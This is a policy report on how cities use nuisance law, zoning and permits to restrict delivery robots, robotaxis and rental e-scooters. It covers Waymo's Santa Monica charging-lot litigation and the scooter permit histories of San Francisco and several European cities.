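# Local nuisance bans and the regulation of autonomous technology

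## What a local nuisance ban is and who can overrule it

A local nuisance ban is a city, town or county rule that forbids or limits one use of a technology, mainly because residents notice the harm or annoyance it causes. Since the early 2010s, cities have applied such rules to ride-hailing cars, drones, rented electric scooters and delivery robots, and more recently to robotaxis (driverless cars that carry paying passengers). Most of the legal tools they use are much older than these technologies.

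In December 2021 Toronto's city council voted to ban sidewalk robots until the province of Ontario had a pilot scheme in place. Tiny Mile had begun delivering restaurant meals in the city in September 2020, using small robots that travelled at up to 6 km/h. In *Automated Micro-Utility Devices* (2021), the city's accessibility committee recommended that the council prohibit such devices on sidewalks and cycle tracks and stop anyone from parking or storing them there. The committee worried that people with low vision or limited mobility, older people and children might find the robots in their way or fail to detect them, as Carey reported in *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots* (2021). Tiny Mile's chief executive complained that the city had done no research.

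Toronto's rule has all the features of a local nuisance ban. It addresses an annoyance that residents can see, an object in their way, and it applies to a specific place, the sidewalk and the cycle track. The council had the power to act because it manages those surfaces. The rule also restricts only one use of the robots, and did not stop Tiny Mile from building or selling them. Lawyers and campaigners have no settled name for this last feature. This report uses "use-specific ban" for a rule that forbids one application of a technology and leaves the technology itself legal. Toronto's treatment of e-scooters is an even clearer example. Shops in the city may sell them, but nobody may ride one on a public street, sidewalk, bicycle lane, trail or park path. The city says it has no authority over sales, and it has asked two federal ministers for stronger rules on unregulated devices.

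Some use-specific bans have little to do with nuisance. In October 2026 Atlanta's council prohibited armed robots, as Ritchie reported in *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott* (2026), and people can support that ban without ever having been bothered by an armed robot. San Francisco's ban on face searches by its police and other departments is a mixed case, because residents rarely see a search and the objection is to surveillance and discrimination. It still belongs in the same history because a city adopted it with city powers.

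Many local bans begin as a moratorium, a temporary halt on permits or operations while officials write rules. Santa Monica, California, kept autonomous delivery vehicles off its pedestrian paths for a year after several people complained of blocked sidewalks, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Council writes new rules for remote controlled delivery vehicles*. Remote-controlled machines could still operate there. Toronto's ban, by contrast, covered Tiny Mile's robots even though human operators steered them from an office.

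### What a city can use

A city's broadest power is the police power, the general authority of a state, often delegated to its cities, to protect health, safety and order. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) notes that in the United States the states hold the police power and the federal government does not. A city uses this power when it sets noise limits or bans smoking in bars.

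Local nuisance bans are closely related to public nuisance law, which lets a government ask a court to stop an unreasonable interference with a right or comfort shared by a community. (A private nuisance harms one person's use of their own land, and that person sues.) A public nuisance suit comes after the trouble has started and targets one defendant, and the judge weighs the seriousness of the harm against the value of the conduct. Gardner (2026), in *A Fairly Helpful Clew*, a history of the doctrine, finds that American judges once refused to treat traffic, blocked views, crowding or falling property values as nuisances. A city relying on that body of law would have had trouble stopping a company whose cars merely added to the traffic. This is one reason councils prefer ordinances, which bind everyone in advance.

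A city also manages its streets and sidewalks, so it can decide who parks there, who may run a business from the kerb and on what terms. Most scooter and robot rules rest on this power, but it is limited because the state usually writes the traffic code. Florida law, for example, gives delivery robots the same rights as pedestrians on the sidewalk. The Miami Herald reported that Coral Gables and Miami Beach have added their own restrictions, after a Coral Gables commissioner objected that the robots do not move aside and leave little room for wheelchairs and strollers.

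Zoning, the power to decide which uses may go on which land, rests on the police power too, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Village of Euclid, Ohio v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926). Euclid, a suburb of Cleveland, had divided its land into districts and barred industry from some of them. Ambler Realty owned land in the path of Cleveland's growth that it said was worth about $10,000 an acre for industry but no more than $2,500 for housing, and it argued that the village was confiscating the difference. The Court sided with the village. It reasoned that whether a use does harm depends on where it is, and wrote that some nuisances are only "a right thing in the wrong place". Its example was a pig, which is no trouble in a barnyard but does not belong in a parlor. The old law of nuisance could therefore help judges decide how far the police power reached.

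Two less famous parts of the opinion matter more today. If the merits of a zoning line are "fairly debatable", judges must defer to the council. A zoning rule may also cover some harmless businesses along with the harmful ones, because a broader rule is easier to enforce. A council therefore does not have to prove that each robotaxi depot would be noisy before it keeps depots out of a residential district. Gardner thinks the Court was wrong to borrow the vocabulary of nuisance without its limits, which had confined judges to cases of serious harm. Gardner objects mainly to the effect on housing, and the proposed remedy, a revival of nuisance law, is contentious. But the burden of proof does differ between nuisance law and zoning, which explains why zoning is attractive to a council that has complaints but little data.

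Culver City, next to Los Angeles, tried to use this power in August 2026. Its zoning code did not define depots for driverless cars, and several operators had asked about opening one. The council considered a 45-day moratorium on building permits for such depots while staff wrote standards. As an urgency measure, the moratorium needed votes from four-fifths of the council. It failed with two members voting yes, one voting no, one abstaining and one stepping aside, according to Culver City's *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026* (2026). The council then told staff to consult everyone involved and bring back an ordinance in September.

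A city's remaining power is over its own operations. Like any employer, it can tell its staff what they may not do, and like any customer, it can refuse to buy a product. San Francisco used this power to stop its police from using facial recognition, so it needed no authority over private companies, and the ban doesn't apply to private shops. States can limit this power too. *Local Authority and Emerging Technology*, a survey by Bauer, Funk and colleagues (2024) for the National League of Cities, counted 17 states with a law regulating how municipalities use the technology.

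### Who can say no

Sometimes a city's own mayor blocks a ban. The Minneapolis council passed an ordinance requiring driverless cars to have a person in them while operating. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and the council failed to override the veto in October 2026, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026).

The usual threat to a ban, though, is the state. The federal Constitution gives American cities no right to govern themselves, and their powers come from their states. For a long time courts read those powers narrowly. In 1868 John Dillon, chief justice of Iowa, wrote that cities derive their powers "wholly" from the legislature. Under what became Dillon's Rule, a city had only the powers the state expressly gave it, those implied by that grant, and those it could not function without. If it was unclear whether a city had a power, judges ruled that it did not. Dillon, like others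 at the time, thought city governments were wasteful and corrupt.

Home rule is a grant by a state that lets a city legislate on local matters without asking for each power. *Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that such a grant can include initiative, which is the authority to act, and immunity, which is protection from being overridden. Missouri adopted the first home rule amendment in 1875, and the early model offered both, but only for "local" or "municipal" affairs, which courts often defined narrowly. In 1953 the American Municipal Association proposed a different model, in which a city may do almost anything the legislature could do and the legislature may cancel any of it. Most home rule states now follow that version. The typical American city therefore has a great deal of initiative and very little immunity, which largely explains why local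 technology bans appear quickly and can be overridden just as quickly.

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's rule. The standard categories of preemption come from disputes between federal and state law, and state courts use similar ones for disputes between state and city law. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
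| Express | The higher law says in words that it displaces local rules | A state statute bars cities from regulating delivery robots, so a city's robot ban is void |
| Field | The higher law covers a subject so fully that it leaves no room for local additions | A state code on robotaxi licences, insurance, testing and crash reports is so detailed that a court strikes down a separate city licence |
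| Conflict | Nobody can obey both rules, or the local rule obstructs the purpose of the higher one | State law requires delivery robots to stay on the sidewalk and a city forbids them there |

Express preemption is the easiest kind for a court to apply, although judges still argue over how much a clause covers. Under one common test for implied preemption, a city may not prohibit what state law permits, and read literally, that rules out almost any local ban of a legal product. *Intrastate Preemption* (Diller, 2007) showed that state courts apply such tests inconsistently and that the businesses a rule would cost money are the ones who usually sue. Wisconsin's supreme court used a test more favorable to localities in *Becker v. Dane County*, a public health case. It looked for an actual withdrawal of local power or a conflict with the state law's logic, purpose or spirit, and held that overlap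 in subject was not enough, as the Brennan Center for Justice's *What Happens When State and Local Laws Conflict* recounts.

When federal law conflicts with a state's police power, the Supreme Court has at times presumed that Congress meant to leave the state alone, though it applies this presumption unevenly. Courts have often started from the opposite presumption when a city's law conflicts with its state's, a leftover of Dillon's Rule. Between 1933 and 1982, seventeen states added provisions on local autonomy to their constitutions, many of which direct judges to read city powers generously. These provisions help cities when a state statute is ambiguous, but do very little when the legislature states its intent plainly.

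State legislatures often overrule local bans. A state can also void a rule that a city has already passed, which the National League of Cities' *Preemption 101* (2020) calls nullification. Texas did this after Denton voters banned fracking. Some states also penalise local officials who keep a forbidden rule on the books. Bauer and colleagues found that 51 percent of states limit local authority in at least one of three areas: AI, ground delivery drones and facial recognition. In 37 percent, state law expands local authority in at least one of them. The survey comes from the cities' own lobby, but anyone can check its counts against the statutes. A city with no power left can still pass a resolution asking for local control, though it doesn't bind operators. San Diego's council passed one on driverless cars in September 2026 (The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, *City Council Passes Resolution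 Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

Outside federations, the chain of authority is shorter. A French mayor has a general duty to maintain order, safety and health in the commune and can issue orders to do so, but the prefect, who represents the national government, can challenge an unlawful order in an administrative court. English councils have had a broad "general power of competence" since 2011, but they may not use it to get around an existing statute, and many of their byelaws take effect only with a minister's approval. Parliament can change this arrangement with an ordinary Act. A city in either country may still ban something from its streets, but it is more likely than a city in a federation to be using a power that national law defines for that purpose.

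### Rules that follow risk

Much of the current debate about AI concerns a different approach, risk-focused regulation, in which duties grow with the severity and likelihood of harm, including harm that has not yet occurred. It has two standard designs, and the European Union's AI Act contains both. The first sorts uses into tiers. The Act prohibits a few practices, such as social scoring, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most other uses alone. The second regulates the model itself, using the computation spent on training as a rough proxy for its capabilities. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce severe dangers. Some American states use a similar threshold to define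 a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The Act's top tier is itself a list of bans on specific uses, so risk-focused regulation and nuisance bans overlap in form. But a nuisance ban generally follows something residents have noticed, while a compute threshold applies before anyone has used the model.

### Two claims about cities

People who look at this history tend to conclude that cities regulated these technologies before states and nations did, and that AI will follow the same path, with local bans growing into wider laws. Marcucci, Kalkar and Verhulst make a strong version of the first claim in *AI Localism in Practice*, writing that cities and states govern AI faster and more directly than national governments because they are closer to the problem. Grouping cities with states makes that claim easier to defend. Diller described the path from local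 bans to wider laws in the case of smoking. About twenty states had near-complete bans in bars and restaurants by 2007, and most acted only after cities had tried such bans and the effect on local business had proved negligible.

Toronto's e-scooter ban is a city decision made under provincial rules. Ontario runs a pilot that lets each municipality decide whether to allow the scooters, and Toronto's council declined to join in May 2021 and again in May 2024. Whether the city went first depends on whether one means the first prohibition or the first rule of any kind.

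Ride-hailing cars and e-scooters are not autonomous, but they serve as precedents because they raised a very similar regulatory problem. Companies put large numbers of vehicles on public streets, often before any rule covered them, and residents complained. Councils responded with the same powers they now use against robots and robotaxis, and the state legislature could overrule them, as it can now. The comparison is weakest on enforcement. An officer can ticket a driver or a scooter rider on the spot, but a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine has no driver, so the city has to take action against the company.

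## From noise complaints to a court order: Waymo's charging lots in Santa Monica

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began charging cars at two lots on Broadway in Santa Monica, California, in November 2024. Voltera Power, a charging company, runs the lots, and SMF Property Holdings owns the land. Dozens of homes stand less than 100 feet away, and many of the cars came and went through a narrow alley. The neighbors' complaints led to a public nuisance suit, which *Lawsuits fly in dispute over Waymo's Santa Monica charging station* (Ferris, 2026) called the first serious dispute over robotaxi charging. The city complained that people could not sleep, and nobody in the case accused the cars of driving badly.

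### Eighty-five beeps

Federal safety rules require electric cars to sound an alert when they reverse. Each Broadway lot held up to 58 cars at times, and they backed in and out of charging spaces all night. Neighbors reported up to 85 beeps in a row, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo hits deadline for ending overnight operations in Santa Monica*. They also complained of humming cars, manhole covers that clunked under the wheels, flashing headlights and workers' conversations. Late on November 2, 2025, cars lined the whole alley, and attendants needed about 20 minutes to clear them. By mid-November the city had logged more than 40 complaints that year from at least 15 residents.

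Some neighbors put traffic cones in the alleys or stood in front of the cars, so that the vehicles behind had to stop too. They called this "stacking the Waymos". Waymo sought a restraining order against one of them but did not get it, Hernandez reported in *Fight between Waymo and Santa Monica goes to court*.

The city had no obvious rule to enforce. State agencies oversee robotaxi operations, and federal rules govern the beep. City staff measured the sound at the lot and found that it did not violate the local noise ordinance, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Santa Monica Orders Waymo to Halt Overnight Operations at Charging Facilities*. So the city negotiated with Waymo. The company closed one lot overnight from mid-March to mid-April 2025 and changed the default beeping in July, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo operations persist despite Nov. 26 deadline to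 end overnight work*. The quieter setting applied only inside the depots, and the federal requirement remained in force on public streets.

On November 18, 2025, the council voted 6-0 to demand, under threat of a lawsuit, that the lots stop operating between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo kept charging cars there past the November 26 deadline. In December the city offered ten narrower demands, including that Waymo admit one vehicle at a time, turn off exterior lights during charging, and keep its cars from circulating within half a mile of the lots overnight. Waymo sued on December 17, asking a court to declare its operations lawful. The city filed its own nuisance claim a week later.

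### What the city had to prove

Section 3479 of the California Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that harms health, offends the senses or obstructs the use of property, if it disturbs the "comfortable enjoyment of life or property". Unlawfully blocking a street or waterway is also a nuisance. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects "an entire community or neighborhood, or any considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if some of them suffer more than others. Section 731 of the California Code of Civil Procedure lets a city attorney sue in the name of the people of the state to end a public nuisance.

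Courts have narrowed that definition, which would cover a noisy school playground if taken literally. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court upheld the two disputed parts of an injunction that San Jose had obtained against a street gang under nuisance law, and explained that an interference must be both substantial and unreasonable. An interference is substantial only if it would significantly disturb normal people in that locality, so disturbing an unusually light sleeper is not enough. To decide whether it is unreasonable, the judge weighs harm against usefulness from the standpoint of an impartial person looking at the whole situation. The defendant must also have knowingly created the interference or helped to create it, according to a 2017 appeal ruling that Justia's *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* quotes alongside the state's standard jury instruction.

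None of these elements depends on whether a person or a computer is reversing the car at 3 a.m., so the law could apply to a driverless fleet without amendment. The lack of a driver complicates traffic tickets but not a nuisance case, because the defendant is the company that runs the operation. Waymo claimed in its complaint that its cars crash a tenth as often as human drivers. In a nuisance case, a court weighs that figure only as part of the activity's usefulness, against lost sleep.

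Proving all this takes a trial, and Santa Monica wanted the noise at night to stop sooner, so it asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that lasts until the trial. A California judge decides whether to grant one by weighing how likely the plaintiff is to win the case and whether the plaintiff would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. The evidence at this stage is mostly written statements, so the judge is predicting the outcome, not deciding the case.

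### Waymo's defense

Waymo's simplest argument was that Santa Monica had approved its charging operation. According to the complaint, the city's October 2023 permits described an automated charging facility for a ride-hailing company's autonomous vehicles, open 24 hours, with some cleaning and light maintenance on site. The city answered that nobody is entitled to run a business as a public nuisance. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit* describes the complaint in detail.

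Waymo's second argument was preemption. Section 65850.7 of California's Government Code is meant to stop cities from obstructing vehicle chargers. The California Attorney General's *Electric Vehicle Charging Station Permit Streamlining Requirements* (2025) says that a city must approve a charging station unless it finds, on substantial evidence, a "specific, adverse impact" on public health or safety. That impact must be significant, quantifiable, direct and unavoidable, measured against written standards that existed when the application was complete. Concerns about looks or zoning do not qualify. The law applies to fleet chargers as well as public ones, and it overrides conflicting local rules even in cities that have their own charters.

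If the Attorney General's reading is right, Santa Monica had little room to refuse the chargers in 2023. In that case, the permits are good evidence that the use was lawful but do little to show that the city thought the noise would be acceptable.

The city replied that the charging laws deal with permits, not with how a company runs a station after building it. The text of the laws gives this some support. The California Legislature's *AB 970*, a 2021 law that added deadlines for permits, keeps a requirement that stations meet state and local health and safety standards. The Attorney General adds that the charging laws do not override other state laws. The nuisance sections of the Civil Code are state law, so a city that sues under them has a stronger case than one relying only on its own ordinance. The hardest legal question in the case seems to be whether nightly closures defeat the purpose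 of the charging statute. A court could decide that they do, because a right to install a charger is less useful if the city can close it for seven hours every night.

Waymo also pointed out that the city had never cited it for a violation or shown that the lots exceeded a noise standard. That is a fair point about the ordinance, but it carries less weight in a nuisance claim, which has no decibel limit. The city attorney's office relied instead on how long the noise lasted, what time it occurred, how close the homes were, and how quiet the area otherwise was at night.

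Waymo had already taken steps to reduce the disturbance. It said that software updates had cut the reversing noise by more than 90 percent. It had planted trees, put up barriers, stopped vacuuming between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m., and halved the time cars spent at the lots. An update on December 15 turned off the cars' base lights during charging and, by the company's estimate, would cut long waits by more than half. Waymo also cited the city's September statement that overnight charging could continue and that noise complaints had subsided. But the city wrote in a November letter that more than half of the year's complaints had arrived since August, which would mean that any lull was brief.

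Waymo also alleged that one resident had blocked entrances, vandalized cars and harassed staff, leading to 53 police reports, and had caused about 15 percent of the congestion incidents. By that figure, about 85 percent of the incidents had some other cause.

### Eighteen days

Judge Bradley Phillips of the Superior Court heard the city's request on July 22, 2026, and granted it on July 27. Waymo could not operate the Broadway lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial.

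Phillips found a reasonable probability that the city would win, because the noise, lights and traffic interfered with residents' comfortable enjoyment of their homes. The city had supported its request with sworn statements from neighbors, some of which appear in Fox LA's *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations* (2026). One mother said the noise woke her autistic five-year-old son two to four nights a week. Phillips accepted that the parties had tried to reduce the problem but found no evidence that their efforts had been "sufficiently successful to eliminate the public nuisance". The mitigation did not help Waymo much because Phillips was concerned with the disturbance that remained, which can still be a nuisance even after large improvements.

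Weighing the harm to each side, Phillips decided that residents stood to lose more. Hall (2026) reported in *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica* that Waymo could still carry passengers in the city overnight, using cars charged and serviced during the day. Waymo disputed this, arguing in its complaint that overnight charging there kept the fleet ready across its Los Angeles service area, and that more than 50,000 rides had started or ended in Santa Monica in November 2025.

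Waymo filed a notice of appeal on July 30 and asked Phillips to suspend the injunction during the appeal, arguing that thousands of riders were already affected. Phillips refused on August 7. *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026) reports that the request contained no new facts and relied mainly on a marketing employee's statement that appeared to be hearsay. Waymo logs every trip, so it could have offered stronger evidence of lost service.

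On August 11 Waymo petitioned the Court of Appeal for a writ of supersedeas, which a higher court uses to suspend a lower court's order during an appeal. The court granted a temporary stay on August 14, before the city had filed its opposition, and Waymo resumed operating around the clock. The injunction had been in force for 18 days. In September, after reading both sides' papers, the court granted the petition, so the injunction is "stayed during the pendency of the appeal".

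Hall (2026), in *Waymo Wins Appeal in Santa Monica Charging Facility Case*, described this as overturning the injunction, but the order Hall quotes only suspends it and does not address whether the lots are a nuisance. The appeal and the trial were both still pending. Phillips had also scheduled a conference for October 23 to review possible fixes at the lots, but local newspapers do not appear to have reported the outcome.

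### What the injunction left alone

Even at full strength, the injunction covered seven hours a night at two addresses. It did not limit how many robotaxis Waymo ran in Santa Monica, which streets they used or how they drove. Phillips' order left out a ban on queuing in nearby alleys and the half-mile overnight limit, two of the city's December demands that would have controlled the cars outside the lots. The city presented this narrow scope as deliberate, saying in *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026), "This case has never been about whether autonomous vehicles belong in Santa Monica."

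The city had little choice but to say this, because the state decides where robotaxis may carry passengers. On August 14, the same day as the temporary stay, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the safety plan for Waymo's expansion to a larger area with a new type of vehicle. San Francisco had already challenged the commission's permits for Waymo in court and lost. A nuisance suit avoids challenging the permits because it concerns how the fleet's use of a piece of land affects the neighbors, as a suit over a bus depot or a data center with loud cooling fans would.

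In response to the dispute, Waymo changed the software that controls how its cars beep, light up and queue at the depots, mostly before any judge had ruled. Complaints and the prospect of a lawsuit were enough to bring about those changes, but not to close the lots at night. The night closure began 20 months after the lots opened and lasted less than three weeks.

A city could avoid such a slow process by writing rules for depots in advance. Santa Monica says it has now adopted a framework for fleet charging near homes, and Culver City's council asked its staff for depot standards two weeks after Phillips' ruling. On the Attorney General's reading, however, a city may not keep chargers out of a residential zone or make approval depend on where they are. Parts of a depot that the chargers do not need, such as a building with bathrooms and refreshments, fall outside the fast-track rules. For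 the chargers themselves, a nuisance suit after the noise has begun may be one of a California city's few remaining options.

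## Bans that became permits: e-scooters and delivery robots

Santa Monica had little say over Waymo's chargers because they stood on private land and state law protected them. Rental e-scooters are parked on sidewalks, which the city manages, so it can require companies to get permission first. Most cities began requiring this only after the scooters had arrived.

Much the same thing then happened in one city after another. A company deliberately put out hundreds of scooters without permission, a strategy ride-hailing firms had already used. Residents complained about people riding on the sidewalk and scooters lying across it. The city ordered the scooters off the street or seized them, wrote a permit that limited how many could come back, and picked a few companies to run them. When the permits ran out some years later, the city either renewed them or stopped allowing rentals.

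### San Francisco in 2018

Bird, LimeBike (now Lime) and Spin began renting scooters in San Francisco in March 2018. Customers unlocked them with an app and could leave them anywhere. Bird's home city, Santa Monica, had already prosecuted the company for operating without the right licence. Bird said it was determined to get along with San Francisco officials, according to Fortune's *The New Battle Between Cities and Ride Sharing Apps* (2018).

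On April 16 the city attorney, Dennis Herrera, sent all three companies cease-and-desist letters saying that their business practices "create a public nuisance and are unlawful". The complaints were about sidewalk riding, blocked sidewalks, missing helmets and two people sharing one scooter, according to Business Insider, which obtained the letters. Most of these complaints concerned riders' conduct, much of which state law already covered. The Frisc notes that California had for years banned scooters from sidewalks, capped their speed at 15 mph and required riders to hold a driver's license, and these rules existed before any city regulated scooter rentals.

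The letters gave the companies until April 30 to produce plans for operating legally. Bird said its letter did not demand an immediate halt, though the one sent to Spin seemed to (Smart Cities Dive, 2018). Meanwhile, city crews kept seizing scooters.

Herrera never had to prove the nuisance in court, because the Board of Supervisors changed the law first. On April 24 it voted unanimously to require a permit from any company that parked shared scooters in public space. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco announces next steps in regulating shared, powered scooters* (2018), companies had to clear their scooters from the sidewalks by June 4 and apply for permits by June 7. After June 4 the city would impound any unpermitted scooter and fine its operator $100 per scooter per day, and a company that kept operating would lose its chance of a permit. The San Francisco Municipal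 Transportation Agency (SFMTA) could issue up to five permits for a one-year pilot, with a combined limit of 1,250 scooters for the first six months and perhaps 2,500 after that. City officials believed that roughly 1,250 were already on the streets, so the initial cap kept the fleet at about the size that had caused the complaints.

Twelve companies applied, and on August 28 the agency's director awarded permits to two, Scoot and Skip, for 625 scooters each. According to *Pilot Powered Scooter Share Permit Program* (Reiskin, 2018), the city had impounded more than 500 scooters and received thousands of complaints that spring, and the agency considered each applicant's record of obeying city rules. Scoot and Skip had offered the most on safety and disabled access, including locks that attach a scooter to a rack. Reiskin wanted two companies instead of five partly because several applicants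 had warned that 250 scooters each would be too few to attract riders. Five companies would also have crowded into the same downtown blocks. Scoot and Skip still had to rewrite their plans for consulting residents.

None of the three companies that had launched in the spring got a permit. Lime asked a judge to block the pilot and lost, and scooters returned in October, run by the two companies that had received permits.

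The exclusion did not last. SFMTA says it made the program permanent in 2019 and issued four permits that October. By the 2021 fiscal year, the companies paying permit fees were Lime, Spin and Bird (which had bought Scoot), the same three that had received Herrera's letters. Lime and Spin still hold the only two permits. They lost a little over a year of business in one city for launching without permission, which is a weak deterrent for companies competing to be first in every city.

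According to the City of Fresno's *City Issues Cease & Desist Letter To Bird Scooters* (2018), Bird launched in Fresno that summer without asking officials for permission. The city ordered the company to remove every scooter by September 9 and keep them out until the two sides had agreed on a policy and a contract.

### What a permit contains

San Francisco's first permit, SFMTA's *Powered Scooter Share Permit Terms and Conditions* (2018), was already long. Lime's current permit, SFMTA's *FY2025-2026 Powered Scooter Share Program Permit (Extended)* (2026), runs to June 2027 and has more requirements. The fees in the table come from Planetizen's *New Chapter in the San Francisco Scooter Wars* (2018) and SFMTA's records.

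| Term | 2018 pilot | Lime's permit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet cap | 625 per company at first | 3,250 |
| Fees | $5,000 to apply, $25,000 a year, plus a $10,000 repair fund | $46,990 in fiscal 2026, plus $100 per added scooter for bike racks |
| Time to move a badly parked scooter | One hour | Two hours |
| Software-enforced zones | No parking | No parking and no riding |
| Sidewalk riding | Company must educate riders | Scooter must have technology that detects it |
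| Data | Live location and the full route of each trip, without names | Same kind of data in a standard format; a scooter that stops sending data must stop operating |

The city has loosened the fleet cap and the deadline for moving scooters but tightened its control through software. Its main tool is geofencing, in which the scooter or its app enforces a boundary drawn on a digital map. Inside the boundary, the app may prevent the rider from ending a rental, or the motor may cut out. The SFMTA can order a new no-parking or no-riding zone with seven days' notice, and Lime must send screenshots to prove compliance. Lime must also give the agency an ordinary customer account with enough credit for at least five short rides a month, a sensible precaution against a company showing regulators a different app from the one the public uses.

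The permit rules cover parking at length because it causes most of the trouble. A scooter has to stand upright in the strip near the curb where trees and trash cans go, and the 2018 rules kept it 15 feet from corners and fire hydrants and off any sidewalk narrower than nine feet. Locks seem to have worked better than instructions. They greatly reduced complaints about littered sidewalks during the pilot, according to Axios' *S.F. scooter pilot has some encouraging results* (2019). Few low-income riders had signed up for the discount plan that the permit required, so the agency tied fleet growth to enrollment. Each company could add 175 scooters once it had enrolled 150 low-income riders, and could double its fleet at 500.

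The permits are cheap. In 2021, Sacramento charged $104 a year for each scooter and 10 cents for each trip (City of Sacramento, 2021). At 10 cents a trip, Lime's roughly 260,000 trips in San Francisco in October 2025 would have cost it about $26,000, more than half of San Francisco's annual program fee. The fines can be much larger. The SFMTA can issue a $150 citation for each badly parked scooter, and between the end of 2023 and May 2026 it issued 16,950 to Lime and 7,150 to Spin. Those citations would total about $3.6 million if the companies paid them all, but the agency can waive fines for a company that consistently fixes problems quickly.

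Those counts come from KQED's *SF's E-Scooter Complaints Have More Than Doubled* (2026), which also analyzed calls to the city's complaint line and found that scooter complaints rose from about 5,000 in 2024 to more than 11,000 in 2025. The SFMTA's board still voted unanimously in May 2026 to allow extensions of both permits to as late as June 2028, and the agency considers both companies to be in good standing. Kate Toran, who runs the program for the agency, attributed part of the rise to changes in the complaint system and to people mistaking other devices for rental scooters. Lime's ridership also more than doubled over the same period, so complaints per ride may not have changed much, though that rate matters little to a resident whose driveway is blocked.

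The permit has also made it easier for the city to treat a scooter as a nuisance. In 2018, Herrera might have had to prove that the scooters were a nuisance. The city's code now declares any shared device parked without authorization a public nuisance, so the city may remove it without showing that it bothered anyone.

### Cities that ended the permits

Paris had gone through the same cycle. After loosely regulated growth in 2018 and 2019, the city chose three companies in 2020, allowed each 5,000 scooters, and required them to slow the scooters automatically in hundreds of zones. Complaints continued. On April 2, 2023, the city asked voters whether to keep rental scooters, and 89 percent of those voting said no. Turnout was about 7.5 percent, or some 103,000 people, so about one registered voter in 15 endorsed the ban. Riders who were not on the electoral roll, including tourists and minors,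 could not vote. The vote was not binding, but the mayor, Anne Hidalgo, had promised to respect it, and the rental scooters were gone by September.

In September 2024 Madrid's mayor announced that the city would withdraw all three rental companies' licences, saying they had failed to control where customers parked. The companies had held the licences for little more than a year. Melbourne's council voted 6–4 in August 2024 to end its contracts with Lime and Neuron early. Prague has since taken a similar step, according to an Agence France-Presse report in The Peninsula (2026).

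Brussels will be the next to ban rental scooters, from January 1, 2027. The regional government made the decision in June 2026, citing accidents, cluttered pavements and use by criminals. It had already tried most of the conditions in San Francisco's permit. It had limited the number of companies to two, Bolt and Dott, and introduced drop-off zones, identity checks for new customers, and speed limits of 20 km/h generally and 8 km/h in the pedestrian zone. These measures appeared to have little effect, according to The Brussels Times' *Everything you need to know about the upcoming e-scooter ban in Brussels* (2026). Incidents involving electric scooters injured 666 people in 2025, 26 percent more than the year before.

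That number is weaker evidence for the ban than it looks, because it counts rented and private scooters together and the ban removes only the rented ones. Bolt argued that private scooters are "unregulated, untraceable and subject to no operator oversight". Bolt has an obvious interest in saying so, but Toran made much the same point in San Francisco, where the agency can hold Lime and Spin to account but has no jurisdiction over private scooters. The argument is stronger for speed than for clutter, since people who own a scooter usually take it indoors. Dirk Lauwers, a professor of mobility, called the Brussels ban "not socially neutral", because users of shared scooters tend to be slightly less educated than bike users and less likely to hold a driving licence.

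Lime, which had lost the competition for a Brussels licence, challenged the choice of Bolt and Dott in 2023. In July 2026 Belgium's Council of State, its highest administrative court, annulled the licences of Bolt, Dott and the bike company Voi. It found that the region had not adequately justified its choices and that parts of the legal framework were unlawful (Browning 2026, *Brussels paves way for up to 24,000 shared bikes under new rules*). For a few weeks it looked as if all the rental scooters and bikes would have to leave by September 1. The region then agreed on a transitional arrangement that keeps the scooters until the end of the year. It also passed a new law under which two or three operators will run 4,000 to 8,000 bikes each from May 2028. A flat ban on scooters is easier to defend in this respect, because a cap on the number of companies gives the rejected ones a reason to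 sue.

Cities had wanted software control of scooters for parking, and in November Brussels was still using it, this time for policing. Dott's scooters now stop automatically in 19 areas that the region has listed as centers of drug dealing, according to The Brussels Times' *Dott to comply with ban on shared e-scooters in Brussels drug hotspots* (2026).

In San Francisco, a transport agency with an appointed board controls the permits, while in the cities that stopped, mayors, councillors or voters made the decision. This is the obvious difference between them, and it may explain why a doubling of complaints led to an extension in San Francisco but not in Paris.

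### Countries that legislated first

American cities wrote scooter permits mostly because no one else had regulated scooters. In other countries, the national government often acted first. Germany legalized e-scooters in June 2019 with a national ordinance that set a top speed of 20 km/h, required an insurance plate and kept riders off sidewalks. Rental companies launched that summer. German cities could not ban the vehicles, so they had to use their control over commercial use of the street. *Drei statt sechs Anbieter* (Westphal, 2026) reports that Cologne, which had six rental companies, long lacked a strong way to control the market. From April 2027, almost eight years after the national law, the city will allow only three companies and 10,000 scooters, half the previous number, according to Express' *Aus für Tausende Leihroller!* (2026). Gelsenkirchen acted sooner, requiring rental companies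 to verify riders' identity in 2024. The companies refused, and their scooters left the city.

Private e-scooters are illegal on Britain's public roads because they count as motor vehicles and lack the necessary approvals. In July 2020 the government began allowing rental scooters in areas whose councils joined a national trial. British councils therefore don't need to ban scooters and instead decide whether to allow rentals.

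Ontario's pilot gives towns the same choice. Orangeville's council voted unanimously in June 2026 not to join, and in the same decision told staff to teach residents how to ride safely (Matthews, 2026, *Orangeville council bans use of e-scooters within town limits*). People were clearly riding already, and one resident complained of scooters darting from the sidewalk into intersections against the lights. The town had no rental company on which the council could impose conditions.

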